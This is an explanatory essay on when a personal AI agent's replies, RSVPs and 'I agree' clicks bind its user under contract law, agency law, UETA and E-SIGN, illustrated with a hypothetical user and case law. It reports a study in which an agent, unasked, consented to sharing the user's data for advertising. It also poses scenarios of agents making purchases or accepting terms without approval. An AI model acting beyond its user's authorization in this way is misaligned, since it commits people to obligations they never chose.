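# What an AI agent's "yes" commits its user to: invitations, replies and contract terms

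## What does it mean for software to commit a person?

A personal AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for an individual, for example by answering messages, replying to invitations and placing orders. People have long delegated such tasks to other people. A secretary may accept a lunch invitation or an estate agent may negotiate a sale, and courts have developed rules over several centuries for when the employer or seller is bound by the result. An AI agent does similar work, but it is not a legal person, and its user may find out what it agreed to only after the other side has started to rely on it. What the user then owes depends partly on contract law, partly on agency law (the rules on acting for someone else) and partly on ordinary manners, since most everyday promises would never lead to a court case.

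Three of the largest AI companies now offer such agents to the general public. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that sends email, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates, for instance to get a higher price for the user's car. Google's agent began as Gemini Spark in May 2026 and is now called Tasks in Gemini. Once connected to a user's Gmail and Google Calendar, it can reply to email threads, RSVP to invitations and move or cancel meetings, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reported in November that it could also phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. It is free for adults in six countries. They can link it to more than 50 outside apps, including the restaurant-booking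 service OpenTable, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

OpenAI calls its agents dots. In one example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reported in December, in *Dots opens up*, that dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords.

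### Nadia's morning

Suppose a user, Nadia, has connected an AI agent to her mail, calendar and payment card. In one morning, the agent accepts an invitation to a dinner for eight people on Saturday and writes "Yes, $2,400 works, please start Monday" to a decorator. It also clicks "I agree" on the sign-up page of a service that costs $39 a month. The terms include automatic renewal and an arbitration clause, which sends any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

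Nadia hasn't read any of it. By noon the host may have bought food for eight, the decorator may have turned away another job, and the service may have charged her card. Each of them received a message or a click from Nadia's accounts, and may have had no way to tell from it that she was in a meeting at the time.

### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

In the common-law systems of the United States and England, a contract usually begins with an offer, which is a proposal complete enough that the other person can close the deal by saying yes. "I'll paint the hall for $2,400, starting Monday" is an offer, but "Halls like yours usually come to about $2,400" is an estimate, and saying yes to it doesn't form a contract. Acceptance means saying yes to an offer, either in words or by conduct such as handing over money or clicking a button. A person who accepts shows assent, which means outward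 agreement to the terms.

The sign of agreement has to be outward because judges cannot know what a person privately intended, and mostly do not look for it. They apply what lawyers call the objective test, asking what a reasonable person on the receiving end would have understood from the words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farm owner wrote out a sale of the farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, then insisted it had been a joke over drinks. The state's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take it seriously.

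The test protects only reasonable belief. A buyer who knows that the seller is joking, or has left a zero off the price, cannot hold the seller to the words. That limit could matter for AI agents. A decorator who knows that nobody read the message before it was sent is in a different position from one who believes Nadia typed it, though how different is open to argument.

The test also has a gap. It allows a court to disregard what Nadia was thinking, so it doesn't matter that she never thought about the decorator. But the test is a method for interpreting a person's words, and it assumes that the words were that person's. When someone else did the talking, a court first needs another set of rules.

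### Acting for someone else

Agency law sets the rules for when a human go-between commits someone else. The person who wants something done is the principal. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for the principal and under the principal's control. What the legal agent agrees to within the limits of the job counts as the principal's own agreement. If a secretary orders paper for the office, the employer owes the stationer the whole bill and the secretary owes nothing.

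Those limits depend on authority, which comes in more than one form. Actual authority is the power that the principal really gave the agent. A seller who writes "accept anything from $400,000 up" to an estate agent has given it explicitly. Often it is implied. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood's introduction to the legal risks of AI shopping agents, gives the example of a whiskey bar's manager who is in charge of the menu and orders supplies for alcohol-free cocktails in January. Her job gave her the power to buy those supplies, even if nobody mentioned them to her.

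An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the principal authorized the agent to act. Suppose an employer has for years told a caterer to settle menus and prices with the secretary, then privately tells the secretary to stop ordering. If the secretary places another order and the caterer doesn't know about the change, the employer has to pay for it, even though the secretary no longer had actual authority to place it.

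Stern and Greenwood illustrate apparent authority with the same bar manager, who tells a distributor that she may sign for the bar. Under the usual doctrine, her word alone would not be enough, because people cannot expand their own authority by claiming to have more. The distributor would have to point to something the owner did, such as making her manager and paying for her earlier orders. This correction matters more for software than for bars. If an AI agent tells a counterpart that it has permission to book, that statement proves little by itself. The agent's apparent authority depends on what the user did that the counterpart could see.

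Ratification is the acceptance of an unauthorized deal after the fact. Suppose an estate agent with instructions to take no less than $400,000 agrees to $390,000. The seller is free to refuse, but a seller who learns what happened and keeps the buyer's deposit has ratified the deal and is bound as if the agent had had authority from the start. Silence can sometimes amount to ratification too, when a principal knows the facts, has the chance to object and goes on enjoying the benefit.

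Lawyers dispute how much of this applies to a program, since software cannot agree to act for anybody. The word "agent" in "AI agent" describes what the software does and implies nothing about its legal status. US electronic-contracting statutes also use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Marketing also confuses the matter. One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you". Taken literally, that would make everything a dot does the user's own act, whatever the user had told it.

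### Whose act, what obligation, what way out

When people argue about whether Nadia is "stuck with" what her agent did, they tend to run three questions together.

1. Does the act count as Nadia's? Lawyers call this step attribution.
2. If it does, does it create an obligation, and of what kind?
3. If there is an obligation, can she undo it, and at what cost?

Human cases show that whether an acceptance counts as a person's own, what obligation it creates, and whether it can be undone are separate questions. When a secretary who manages the diary accepts a lunch, the acceptance is plainly the employer's. Nobody expects a lawsuit if the employer cancels, but the employer still owes the host at least an apology and decent notice. A commitment here means an obligation to the counterpart, either contractual, which a court would enforce, or social, which it would not. Someone who orders a coat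 from a shop with a 30-day returns policy has certainly made a contract, but can get out of it by posting the coat back in time. If a stranger forges a person's signature on a loan, that person has no contract to undo, though it may take months to persuade the lender of that.

The order of the questions matters too. Someone who says "that was not me" and someone who says "I would like to cancel" may both want their money back, but the second sounds as if they accept that there was an agreement. If Nadia writes to the decorator to call off Monday, she may be conceding the first question without noticing. A refund can also arrive before anyone has answered the first two questions, because a bank can reverse a card payment without deciding whether the cardholder owed the money.

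Makers' help pages also blur the distinctions between these three questions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task," and adds that this covers mistakes and unexpected purchases. That answers, at most, a fourth question, about how Google and its user divide the blame between themselves. The decorator is not a party to that arrangement, so it doesn't determine whether the decorator has a contract.

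"Undo" has a similar double meaning. Google explains that a user can reverse something the agent did in Gmail or Calendar by following a link in the agent's confirmation and making the change in that app. That is enough for a calendar entry that only the user sees. Changing an RSVP also corrects the calendar, but the host may already have bought food for eight people when only seven are coming.

Nadia's three acts raise different questions. With the dinner, hardly anyone would dwell on attribution, but it is unclear what sort of obligation a "yes" creates for someone who never said it. The decorator's case raises the first two questions: whose message it was, and whether a single line about a price and a start date completed a contract. The subscription raises all three, because the click came with a renewal term and an arbitration clause that Nadia has never seen, and the arbitration clause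 may determine where she can dispute the rest.

### Read, approved or unread

An AI agent can take part in a message in at least three ways. It may write a draft, which commits nobody until the user sends it. It may write a message, show it to the user and send it once the user approves. Or it may write and send a message without anyone reading it first.

TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes an example of the middle case. The reporter asked ChatGPT to send an email, clicked "Details" to see the exact text, and then clicked "Allow". A message like that, which the user read and approved, is an AI-drafted reply. The software chose the words, but the reporter decided to send them, much as an executive does when signing a letter that a secretary has typed. An automated reply is a message that the AI agent composed and sent without the user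 reading it first. All three of Nadia's acts, including the click, belong with automated replies because she saw neither the terms nor the button.

If these agents work as their makers describe, this should not happen often. Meta states that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Google designed its agent to ask for confirmation before sending communications, making purchases or submitting web forms. In Chrome, Google also lists "accepting terms of service" among the steps that the agent may hand back to the user. An agent that strictly followed those rules would have stopped for Nadia at the decorator's email and again at the sign-up page.

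The software might not have stopped to ask the user, for several reasons. The user may have given permission in advance. Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported, and a user can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. Users likewise define what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The task may also run on a schedule while the user is offline, and Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended action. Or the software may make a mistake, and Google lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among the possible errors of its browsing agent.

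If Nadia had set a rule that her agent could accept any quote under $3,000, she had already made a general decision that covered the decorator's quote. If the agent ignored a setting that required it to ask her first, she made no such decision, and at most, one could say that she chose to use a product that sometimes fails.

Approval without reading is harder to classify. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, and the TechRadar reporter had to click again to see the message's full text before allowing it. A user in a hurry could skip that click. The message would go out unread, like an automated reply, but the log would show that a person had approved it. Anyone who later had to decide what the user agreed to would probably start with the log.

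The decorator cannot tell these cases apart, because he gets the same sentence from the same address whether Nadia considered every word, tapped "Allow" in a lift or was asleep. The cases differ in the instructions she gave, the permissions she set and the record of what she saw, and he can see none of this when he must decide whether to keep Monday free.

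## Is the user bound when an agent clicks "I agree"?

When Nadia's agent took out the $39 subscription, no person was present on either side. The service's server displayed a page, the agent clicked "I agree", and the server opened an account and charged her card. Lawyers used to worry that an exchange like this couldn't be a contract, because a contract requires two minds to agree. US lawmakers answered that worry in 1999 and 2000, when the programs they had in mind mostly reordered stock and processed web orders.

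In the United States, most of the answer is in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). A model statute becomes law only where a state legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted UETA, with minor variations, according to the law firm Proskauer. Gabriel (2000), a member of the drafting committee, explains that the states needed it because much of the law assumed paper documents, which put electronic deals at legal risk.

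The official comments on the sections explain the text, and judges often rely on them to interpret it, but they are not law. The commissioners state in a note at the front that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute", and ordinary contract rules still decide most of what the parties owe each other.

### The program as a tool

UETA covers dealings between people in business, commercial or governmental affairs. These people can be private individuals, as in one comment's example of Alice selling her car to Bob for $2,000 through an auction site. UETA therefore covers the decorator's job and the subscription, but not a dinner among friends, so it has no bearing on whether Nadia must turn up on Saturday.

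Under section 2(6), an electronic agent starts a dealing or responds to one without review by an individual. An automated reply fits that description, but an AI-drafted reply that Nadia approved before it went out probably doesn't. The federal definition, which Proskauer quotes, adds that the review must be missing "at the time of the action or response", so today's click would still be the work of an electronic agent even if Nadia had set a spending rule last week.

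Kerr's *Spirits in the Material World*, published the same year as UETA, weighed two ways lawmakers could fit such devices into contract law: treating them as legal persons or as extensions of the people who use them. The commissioners took the second approach. They wrote in their comment that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

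The commissioners assumed in the comment that a program stays within its preset instructions, but they predicted that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", perhaps within the useful life of the Act. If so, they wrote, courts may construe the definition accordingly. Nadia's agent has reached that stage, because she wrote no rule about which service to join, and a model chose the steps after she gave it a task. The words of section 2(6) are broad enough to cover it, but it is less certain that the reason for treating it as a tool still holds.

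### Did both sides agree to deal electronically?

UETA applies only if each party has agreed to conduct the transaction by electronic means. Under section 5(b), a court can infer that agreement from the context and the parties' conduct. In one of the drafters' examples, Joe hands out a business card with his email address. The recipient may reasonably assume that Joe will do business by email, but not that he will use email for unrelated matters. Someone who orders from an online bookshop has likewise shown a willingness to deal online. A clause consenting to electronic transactions on page 3 of a paper form probably doesn't show agreement if the buyer has never dealt with the seller electronically.

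Nadia connected software to her mail and her payment card, which strongly suggests that she was willing to deal electronically. But she had never had any contact with this service. The service could observe only the agent's conduct, and a court that treated the agent's visit as proof of her willingness would be assuming that the visit counted as hers. The court would be safer relying on how she set up the agent.

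The service must have agreed as well. In *Delegating to Machines*, a presentation by company and law-firm lawyers to privacy professionals, Mathews, Radke and colleagues (2026) ask whether a merchant has consented to deal with AI agents at all. Section 5(b) seems to require only consent to the electronic medium, which a business with an online sign-up page has plainly given, whoever or whatever fills in the form. If a court found that one side had not agreed, UETA would not apply, but the contract might still be valid under other law.

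### A contract that nobody knew about

Under section 14(1), a contract may be formed by the interaction of two programs, "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or the resulting terms. Section 14(2) covers interactions between a program and a person, as when someone buys a book from an automated shop. Under section 14(3), the substantive law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

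According to the comment, the missing human intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts within limits the carmaker has set, so the same business programs and uses the machine. With a personal AI agent, those roles belong to different parties. Proskauer points out that a developer might build a shopping agent to favor a commercial partner even when the partner's prices are worse for the user. The developer's intention is a poor substitute for Nadia's. She contributed the use, by turning the agent on, connecting it to her accounts and giving it something to do.

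International law has a similar rule in article 12 of the 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed each step an automated system took. The convention applies between businesses in different countries and excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not govern Nadia's subscription. UNCITRAL, the UN commission that prepared the convention, has since produced a model law on automated contracting, accompanied by the *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024).

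These rules only remove one reason for striking down a contract. A contract still needs its other elements, such as an offer, an acceptance and two identifiable parties. Scholz (2018) warns that UETA's wording could be read more boldly, to mean that every supposed contract made by an algorithm is properly formed simply because it is electronic. In Scholz's view, that reading would invite fraud and market manipulation. It also fits poorly with section 14, which says that a contract "may" be formed. The statute is also easy to underrate. Hoffman, who writes on contract law, faults a fellow scholar's account of contracts between language models for not seriously engaging with section 14, although 49 states have adopted it.

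### Whose click was it?

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound (15 USC 7001(h)). The Act does not define "legally attributable". According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left the matter to existing common law.

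E-SIGN also gives way to state law in many cases. Wittie, an observer at the UETA drafting committee, explains that qualifying state statutes may "modify, limit or supersede" E-SIGN's main provisions, and UETA is the usual example. New York's electronic signature law has no clause on electronic agents, so Proskauer suggests a court there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording is close to circular, but the section's comment explains that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. It gives three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to the buyer: the buyer types her own name, an employee with authority types it for her, or her computer, programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within certain limits, issues an order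 with her name on it.

Nadia's agent most resembles that computer, but the buyer in the example had decided in advance when the machine should order. Nadia may have given her agent only a goal, and the decision to subscribe to something to reach it came from a model built by another company.

The drafters' introductory note can support either side. In one passage, the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. In another, attribution is "left to law outside this Act". The second passage is closer to the enacted text, since section 9 makes attribution depend only on whose act it was, and according to its comment, the section doesn't change existing rules on attribution. For most purchases, the choice between the two readings makes little difference. If a user told an agent to buy running shoes and it did,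 the user will find it hard to argue under any body of law that the purchase was someone else's.

Whether the user is bound can also depend on who has to prove where a message came from. Kaner's *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA* compared the 1999 drafts of UETA and UCITA, a sister statute for software contracts, from the customer's side. Under the UCITA draft, if the parties had agreed on a security procedure, such as a digital signature, a message was attributed to whomever the procedure identified. A customer could avoid this only by proving that the message did not come from anyone she had entrusted with the task, anyone with access to her equipment, or anyone who had got the means from a source she controlled. If a thief used her key and the crime went unsolved, the message was still attributed to her. Kaner wrote that "UETA makes no presumptions," and the final version of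 UETA made none either.

Under a rule like UCITA's, the service could attribute the click to Nadia by showing that someone used her credentials, since she had given them to the agent herself. Under UETA, a login and a card number are only evidence. They are good evidence that the click came from Nadia's account and not from a stranger, but they don't show what she had asked the agent to do.

TinyFish reports that in 1999 a working group sent UETA's drafters a preliminary memorandum proposing that the law treat an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts. The user would still have had defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish does not report how the group defined unpredictability. UETA as adopted includes neither that rule nor the list of defenses. Its comments allow a person to show fraud, forgery or "other invalidating cause",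 and mention that a hacker may have sent the message. They don't discuss a program that works as designed but does something its user could not have foreseen, which is probably the most likely complaint about an AI agent today.

A program's act is easier to trace to a person when the program is predictable. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at roughly 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange had reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. To decide what the trader had known, the judges looked at the state of mind of its programmer, because the program could only do what the programmer had built it to do. They ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. As TinyFish notes, the judges confined this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the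 same input. A language model can make different choices when given the same input, and nobody specified those choices in advance.

### Clickwrap, browsewrap and bots

Even if the click counts as Nadia's, what she agreed to is still unsettled. Online businesses present their terms in two main ways. In clickwrap, the customer must click a button or tick a box marked "I agree", and the terms are on the page or behind a link next to it. In browsewrap, the terms are behind a link, often at the foot of the page, and the site's owner treats continued use of the site as acceptance.

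US courts generally ask whether the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the customer then plainly signaled assent. The customer need not have read the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had clicked to download free software, because they would have had to scroll down the page to see any mention of the license terms. If the same notice had been beside the button, the clause might well have bound people who ignored it.

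Courts therefore usually enforce clickwrap terms and often decline to enforce browsewrap terms, at least against consumers. Whether they enforce browsewrap terms depends heavily on whether the visitor knew about them, and that was the main issue in the first cases where the visitor was a program.

In *Register.com v. Verio*, a company that registered domain names had to let the public look up who owned each name. Verio sent a software robot to search the records every day and then marketed its own services to the new owners. Each reply came with terms forbidding the use of the data for mass solicitation, but Verio objected that the terms arrived only after the data did. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against Verio, comparing it to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and notices the price sign only on the way out. Not having seen the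 sign might be an excuse on the first day, but Verio admitted that it knew the terms.

In *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services* (2005), Cairo's search site for local shopping deals used programs to copy store promotions from web pages that Crossmedia ran. A notice on those pages made their use subject to terms, which required any lawsuit to be filed in Illinois. Cairo sued in California and argued that it had not agreed to the terms. The federal trial judge dismissed the case, holding that Cairo's repeated, automated use of the pages, with actual or imputed knowledge of the terms, was enough to bind it.

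The third dispute, *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), ended without a ruling on whether a crawler can accept a contract for its owner. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, had sent a crawler over Suzanne Shell's website, where a notice said that anyone who copied its pages was entering into a contract and owed her large fees. The Archive argued that no human being had seen the notice. A federal judge in Colorado dismissed several of Shell's claims but declined to dismiss the contract claim at that early stage, because the Archive's argument depended on facts outside the written pleadings. The parties settled soon afterwards.

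Verio and Cairo lost because people at those companies knew, or should have known, what the terms were, and their robots kept collecting data. A consumer whose agent visits a page once, while she is in a meeting, is closer to Verio on its first day, before it had reason to know the terms. However, these robots only copied or requested data, and none of them clicked a button marked "I agree".

### Terms that only the agent saw

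Nadia's agent clicked such a button. If she had clicked it herself, she would have had little basis for objecting. Her best argument is that the service showed its terms only to her software.

The service would reply that she had the same chance to read the terms as any other customer and chose to send a program instead. People who set up an agent to sign up for things know that sign-up pages have terms, even if they don't know what the terms are. The server received the same click it would have received from Nadia, and under the objective test the service could treat it as her agreement. It would also be strange if a customer who read an arbitration clause were bound by it while a neighbor who delegated the click to an agent was not. TinyFish summarizes a similar argument by Ayres and Balkin that, because contract law goes by outward signs and not private intent, a person who deploys an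 AI contracting agent cannot get out of a contract by pleading ignorance of what the agent did.

Nadia can answer that the usual rule, which binds people to terms they didn't read, assumes a person in front of the page. The UETA comment on click-through deals makes the same assumption. In its example, a website visitor must click "I agree" before she can download information, and the commissioners think the click should bind her, provided she clicked "after having the ability to see the conditions on use". *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) notes that courts usually reject claims that standard online terms are unfair, partly because the customer could have reviewed them and went ahead anyway. Patel argues that this defense is much weaker when the user was never on the page where the terms appeared.

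Section 14(1) allows a contract to form without anyone knowing the terms, but that does not help the service here. Under section 14(3), ordinary law still determines which terms are part of the contract, and that depends on notice.

The service also has some trouble keeping its theories consistent. In agency law, what a legal agent learns on the job generally counts as known to the principal, so showing terms to a human assistant would normally be as good as showing them to Nadia. But that rule is about people, and the service has relied on the software being a tool to make the click hers. A tool doesn't learn anything that the law could treat as its owner's knowledge. The service can get around this because a court need not find that anybody actually knew the terms. The court can instead ask whether a reasonable person in Nadia's position would have realized that terms applied and could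 have looked them up. A reasonable person would have realized this if she had asked her agent to take out a subscription, but might not have if she had asked it to compare prices.

Long before these agents existed, Reagle (1999), in *Agent*, described a better arrangement using P3P, an experimental web standard for agreeing on privacy terms. A user, Alice, would tell her software which uses of her data she accepted, for instance only to complete the current transaction. A website would publish its practices in a corresponding code. If its practices fit her preferences, the software would agree for her; otherwise, it could ask her or leave. Alice wouldn't read the website's terms, but she would have decided in advance what kind of terms she accepted, which makes it much easier to call the resulting agreement hers.

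Reagle also listed the ways this could go wrong. Alice might not know what she wants, or the software might record her wishes badly or misapply them. The website could not detect whether Alice had actively considered its proposal. Today's agents can read terms written for people, so they don't need the special code, but they still need their users' preferences. If Nadia never told her agent what she thinks about arbitration, it had nothing to compare the clause with.

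The outcome may depend most on what the service knew. If the agent looked like an ordinary browser, the service has a good case for treating the click as a customer's. If the agent identified itself as an AI agent, the service knew that quite possibly no person was looking at the page. It could have emailed Nadia the terms and asked her to confirm, and if it chose not to, a court might reasonably give it less benefit of the doubt.

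### Arbitration clauses

Disputes over terms that only an agent saw will probably center on arbitration clauses. In March 2026, Mathews and colleagues still listed whether an AI agent's acceptance of terms binds the user as an open question, and asked separately about arbitration provisions. They wrote that the law should perhaps always require a human for certain acts, including accepting an arbitration clause. In their view, an agent's click on "I agree" is not automatically invalid, but it is a "litigation magnet". They predicted that cases on "AI assent" would test whether arbitration clauses hold.

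The best-known ruling on consumer AI agents from that period, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned whether an agent may enter a site. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity, an AI company, from sending its shopping agent into password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Mathews and colleagues report that the judge relied on computer-access statutes and found that a user's permission is not enough if the site's owner forbids the agent. Perplexity appealed the next day. The ruling did not decide whether a site's terms bind the user of an agent that the site lets in.

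### Nadia's $39 subscription

Suppose first that Nadia told her agent, "Sign me up for the $39 plan." UETA applies in her state, since a consumer subscription is a commercial transaction and both she and the service were willing to deal online. Under section 14, a contract can form even though no human was involved. The click carried out her instruction, so section 9 attributes it to her. She knew the price and that the plan was monthly, so she can hardly claim surprise when the service charges her again next month. She almost certainly has a contract. She can argue that she wasn't there to see the arbitration clause, but she chose the service and sent the agent to its sign-up page, so a court would probably treat her like any other customer who clicked without reading.

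Suppose instead that she wrote, "Find me something to design party invitations, up to $50," and the agent compared several products and picked this one. The $39 is within her budget, but she may have meant a single purchase. Patel gives a similar example, in which a household shopping agent buys a suitable replacement product, but its terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Patel argues that the more an agent chooses among sellers and products, the harder it becomes to say that the user assented to the exact deal. Nadia could accept that she owes the first $39 and still deny that she agreed to renewals. She also has a better argument against the arbitration clause, because she hadn't chosen the company whose terms she would have needed to look up.

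If she asked only for a comparison of prices, she didn't ask the agent to sign up for anything, and whether its click still commits her depends on the rules about authority. Researchers have seen an agent go beyond its task in a milder way. TinyFish describes a controlled study, accepted for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in which an agent had to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. Without asking, the agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalized advertising, because it had concluded that the step was required. The user had authorized a subscription and had never considered the advertising.

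Nadia's later actions could weaken her position in any of these versions. The service will probably send a welcome email with a link to its terms. Under section 15 of UETA, an email can count as received even if no individual knows it has arrived, so it can count even if her agent files it unread. Receiving the email doesn't mean she agrees to the terms, but if she opens it, sees them and keeps using the service for three months, she begins to look like Verio, which kept using a service every day though it knew the terms.

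If Nadia does object, the way she frames her objection may determine who decides it. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that when a contract contains an arbitration clause, a claim that the whole contract is invalid normally goes to the arbitrator. The Court distinguished that from the question of whether the parties ever concluded an agreement, and in *Granite Rock v. Teamsters* (2010) it confirmed that judges generally decide whether a contract was formed. So if Nadia argues that the subscription was a bad and unfair deal, she may have to do so before a private arbitrator. If she says she never agreed to anything, because neither the click nor the terms were hers, she can ask a judge to decide that first.

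## When does a short reply by email or message become a contract?

Nadia's one-line email reply to the decorator, "Yes, $2,400 works, please start Monday," can be enough to form a contract, even without the page of terms and "I agree" button that the subscription service had. In English law, people can make binding contracts in conversation, by text, on WhatsApp or by email, according to Mondaq's *Email Footers*, and US courts take much the same view.

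### From a quote to a deal

A one-line reply can complete a contract only if it accepts definite terms. Courts usually look for the parties, the job or goods, and the price, and they consider whether the two sides still had to agree on anything essential. Judges can often fill smaller gaps, such as the payment date, with a reasonable or customary term.

The offer must also still be open. An offer ends when the person who made it withdraws it, when its deadline passes or when the other side rejects it. *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (Pearce, 2019), an English county court judgment, describes a typical negotiation. In March 2018, Christine Rees's solicitor offered to sell her neighbors her small plot and jetty on Lake Windermere for £200,000, and gave them until 4 p.m. the next day. Their solicitor rejected this about an hour later. The following afternoon he offered £175,000, and Rees accepted.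 If the neighbors had instead tried to accept the £200,000 offer, Rees could have refused, because their rejection had ended it. An AI agent working through an old inbox could easily say yes to a decorator's quote that has lapsed. Its reply would then be a new offer, which the decorator could accept or refuse.

A reply that changes the terms, such as "Yes, if you can do it for $2,200", is also a new offer. And people can agree on every term but choose not to be bound yet. English solicitors do this by heading their emails "subject to contract", which means neither side is committed until both sign a formal document. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Automatically generated email signature creates a valid contract* suggests putting the phrase in an email's title where appropriate. Both solicitors in the Windermere deal used it too late, after they had confirmed the terms by email. Rees's solicitor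 claimed he had used it because he thought nobody was bound yet, but he dropped that claim at trial.

New York courts expect a party that does not want to be bound until a formal contract is signed to say so clearly. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the state's highest court enforced a loan sale agreed through an auction and emails in *Stonehill Capital Management v. Bank of the West* (2016), even though the parties never signed a formal contract. The bank had accepted the bid "subject to" the signing of an acceptable sale agreement, but the judges found those words too ambiguous to show that it did not mean to be bound.

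A sender's private reservation doesn't prevent a contract. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, Zehmer agreed to sell Lucy his farm in a contract written on the back of a restaurant bill, but whispered to his wife that it was a joke, so that Lucy would not hear. The court doubted that he was joking, but held that the sale would stand even if he was (opinion reproduced in Cogan, *Contracts*, 2022). It relied on what Lucy could see. The two men had discussed the sale for forty minutes, Zehmer had changed "I" to "We" so that his wife could sign too, and he had let Lucy put the paper in his pocket.

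### Which contracts need a signature?

Lucy testified that Zehmer had agreed years earlier to sell him the same farm for $20,000. That agreement was only spoken, and Zehmer backed out. A sale of land is the standard example of a contract that needs a signed document. The rule goes back to England's Statute of Frauds of 1677, which Parliament passed to stop people from inventing contracts and proving them with false witnesses. Most US states still apply a version of it to sales of land, promises to pay someone else's debt, agreements that can't be performed within a year, and sales of goods for $500 or more. Without a signature, the contract may still be valid, but a court generally won't enforce it.

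Most everyday deals fall outside these categories. A small job that two people agree on and finish within days isn't worth the paperwork. Even for expensive goods, the rule usually stops mattering once the buyer has received and paid for them.

The decorator mainly sells labor and could finish the hall in a few days, so the general rule doesn't require Nadia's signature. But some US states have consumer laws that require a written contract for home improvements above a certain price. If one of those laws covers painting where she lives, Nadia may have a defense unrelated to AI.

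The best-known rulings on emojis and email footers come from areas where the law did require a signature, so they involve a stricter test than the one the decorator has to meet.

### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

Saskatchewan requires a signed written record, with some exceptions, for sales of goods worth C$50 or more. Keene (2023), in *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd*, held that a thumbs-up emoji met this requirement. A grain buyer, Kent Mickleborough, had texted flax prices to several farmers, which was only an invitation to do business. After phoning one of them, Chris Achter, he drew up a contract for 87 tonnes at C$669.26 a tonne, to be delivered in November 2021. He signed it and texted Achter a photo of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract", and Achter replied with a thumbs-up.

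Achter's crop failed and he delivered nothing. By the end of November, flax was selling for C$1,614.09 a tonne, and the grain company sued for the difference, C$82,200.21. Achter testified that the emoji meant only that he had received the contract.

Justice Keene relied on the history between the two men. Three times in 2020, Mickleborough had texted Achter a photo of a wheat contract and asked him to confirm it. Achter replied "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and delivered the wheat each time. A reasonable bystander who knew this would read the thumbs-up as another yes. Keene also treated it as a signature, because it came from Achter's own phone number and showed that he accepted the contract.

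In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the province's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling by two votes to one, with Chief Justice Leurer writing for the majority and Barrington-Foote dissenting. All three judges agreed that the men had made a contract. Leurer reasoned that any mark can be a signature if it identifies its maker and shows an intention to contract, and that the emoji and its accompanying sender data did both. He added that several provinces had abolished the signature rule for sales of goods, British Columbia as early as 1958, without apparent worry about commercial chaos.

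In dissent, Barrington-Foote objected that this would turn every texted "yes" into a signature and make the signature requirement meaningless. In his view, signing means putting one's name, or a mark that stands for it, on a document. He thought the law requires a signature partly to make people stop and think before they commit themselves. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025).

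Leurer acknowledged that the emoji might not have counted as a signature without the earlier dealings, and left that question open. An AI agent can also build up a history of dealings. If Nadia's agent had hired the same decorator three times by writing "Sounds good", and she had paid him each time, she would struggle to argue that a fourth "Sounds good" was only polite. The same words would be much less clear if sent to a decorator she had never used.

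### Names added by software

Rees also tried to get out of her deal. After accepting the £175,000 by phone, her solicitor emailed the terms to the other side and ended with "Many thanks". Microsoft Outlook added his name, job title and firm underneath. The neighbors' solicitor confirmed by email, and a tribunal canceled the hearing of their dispute. Rees then refused to go through with the sale. By the trial she had conceded every point except whether the email was signed. English law requires a signature on a contract to sell land, and she argued that an automatic footer was not one.

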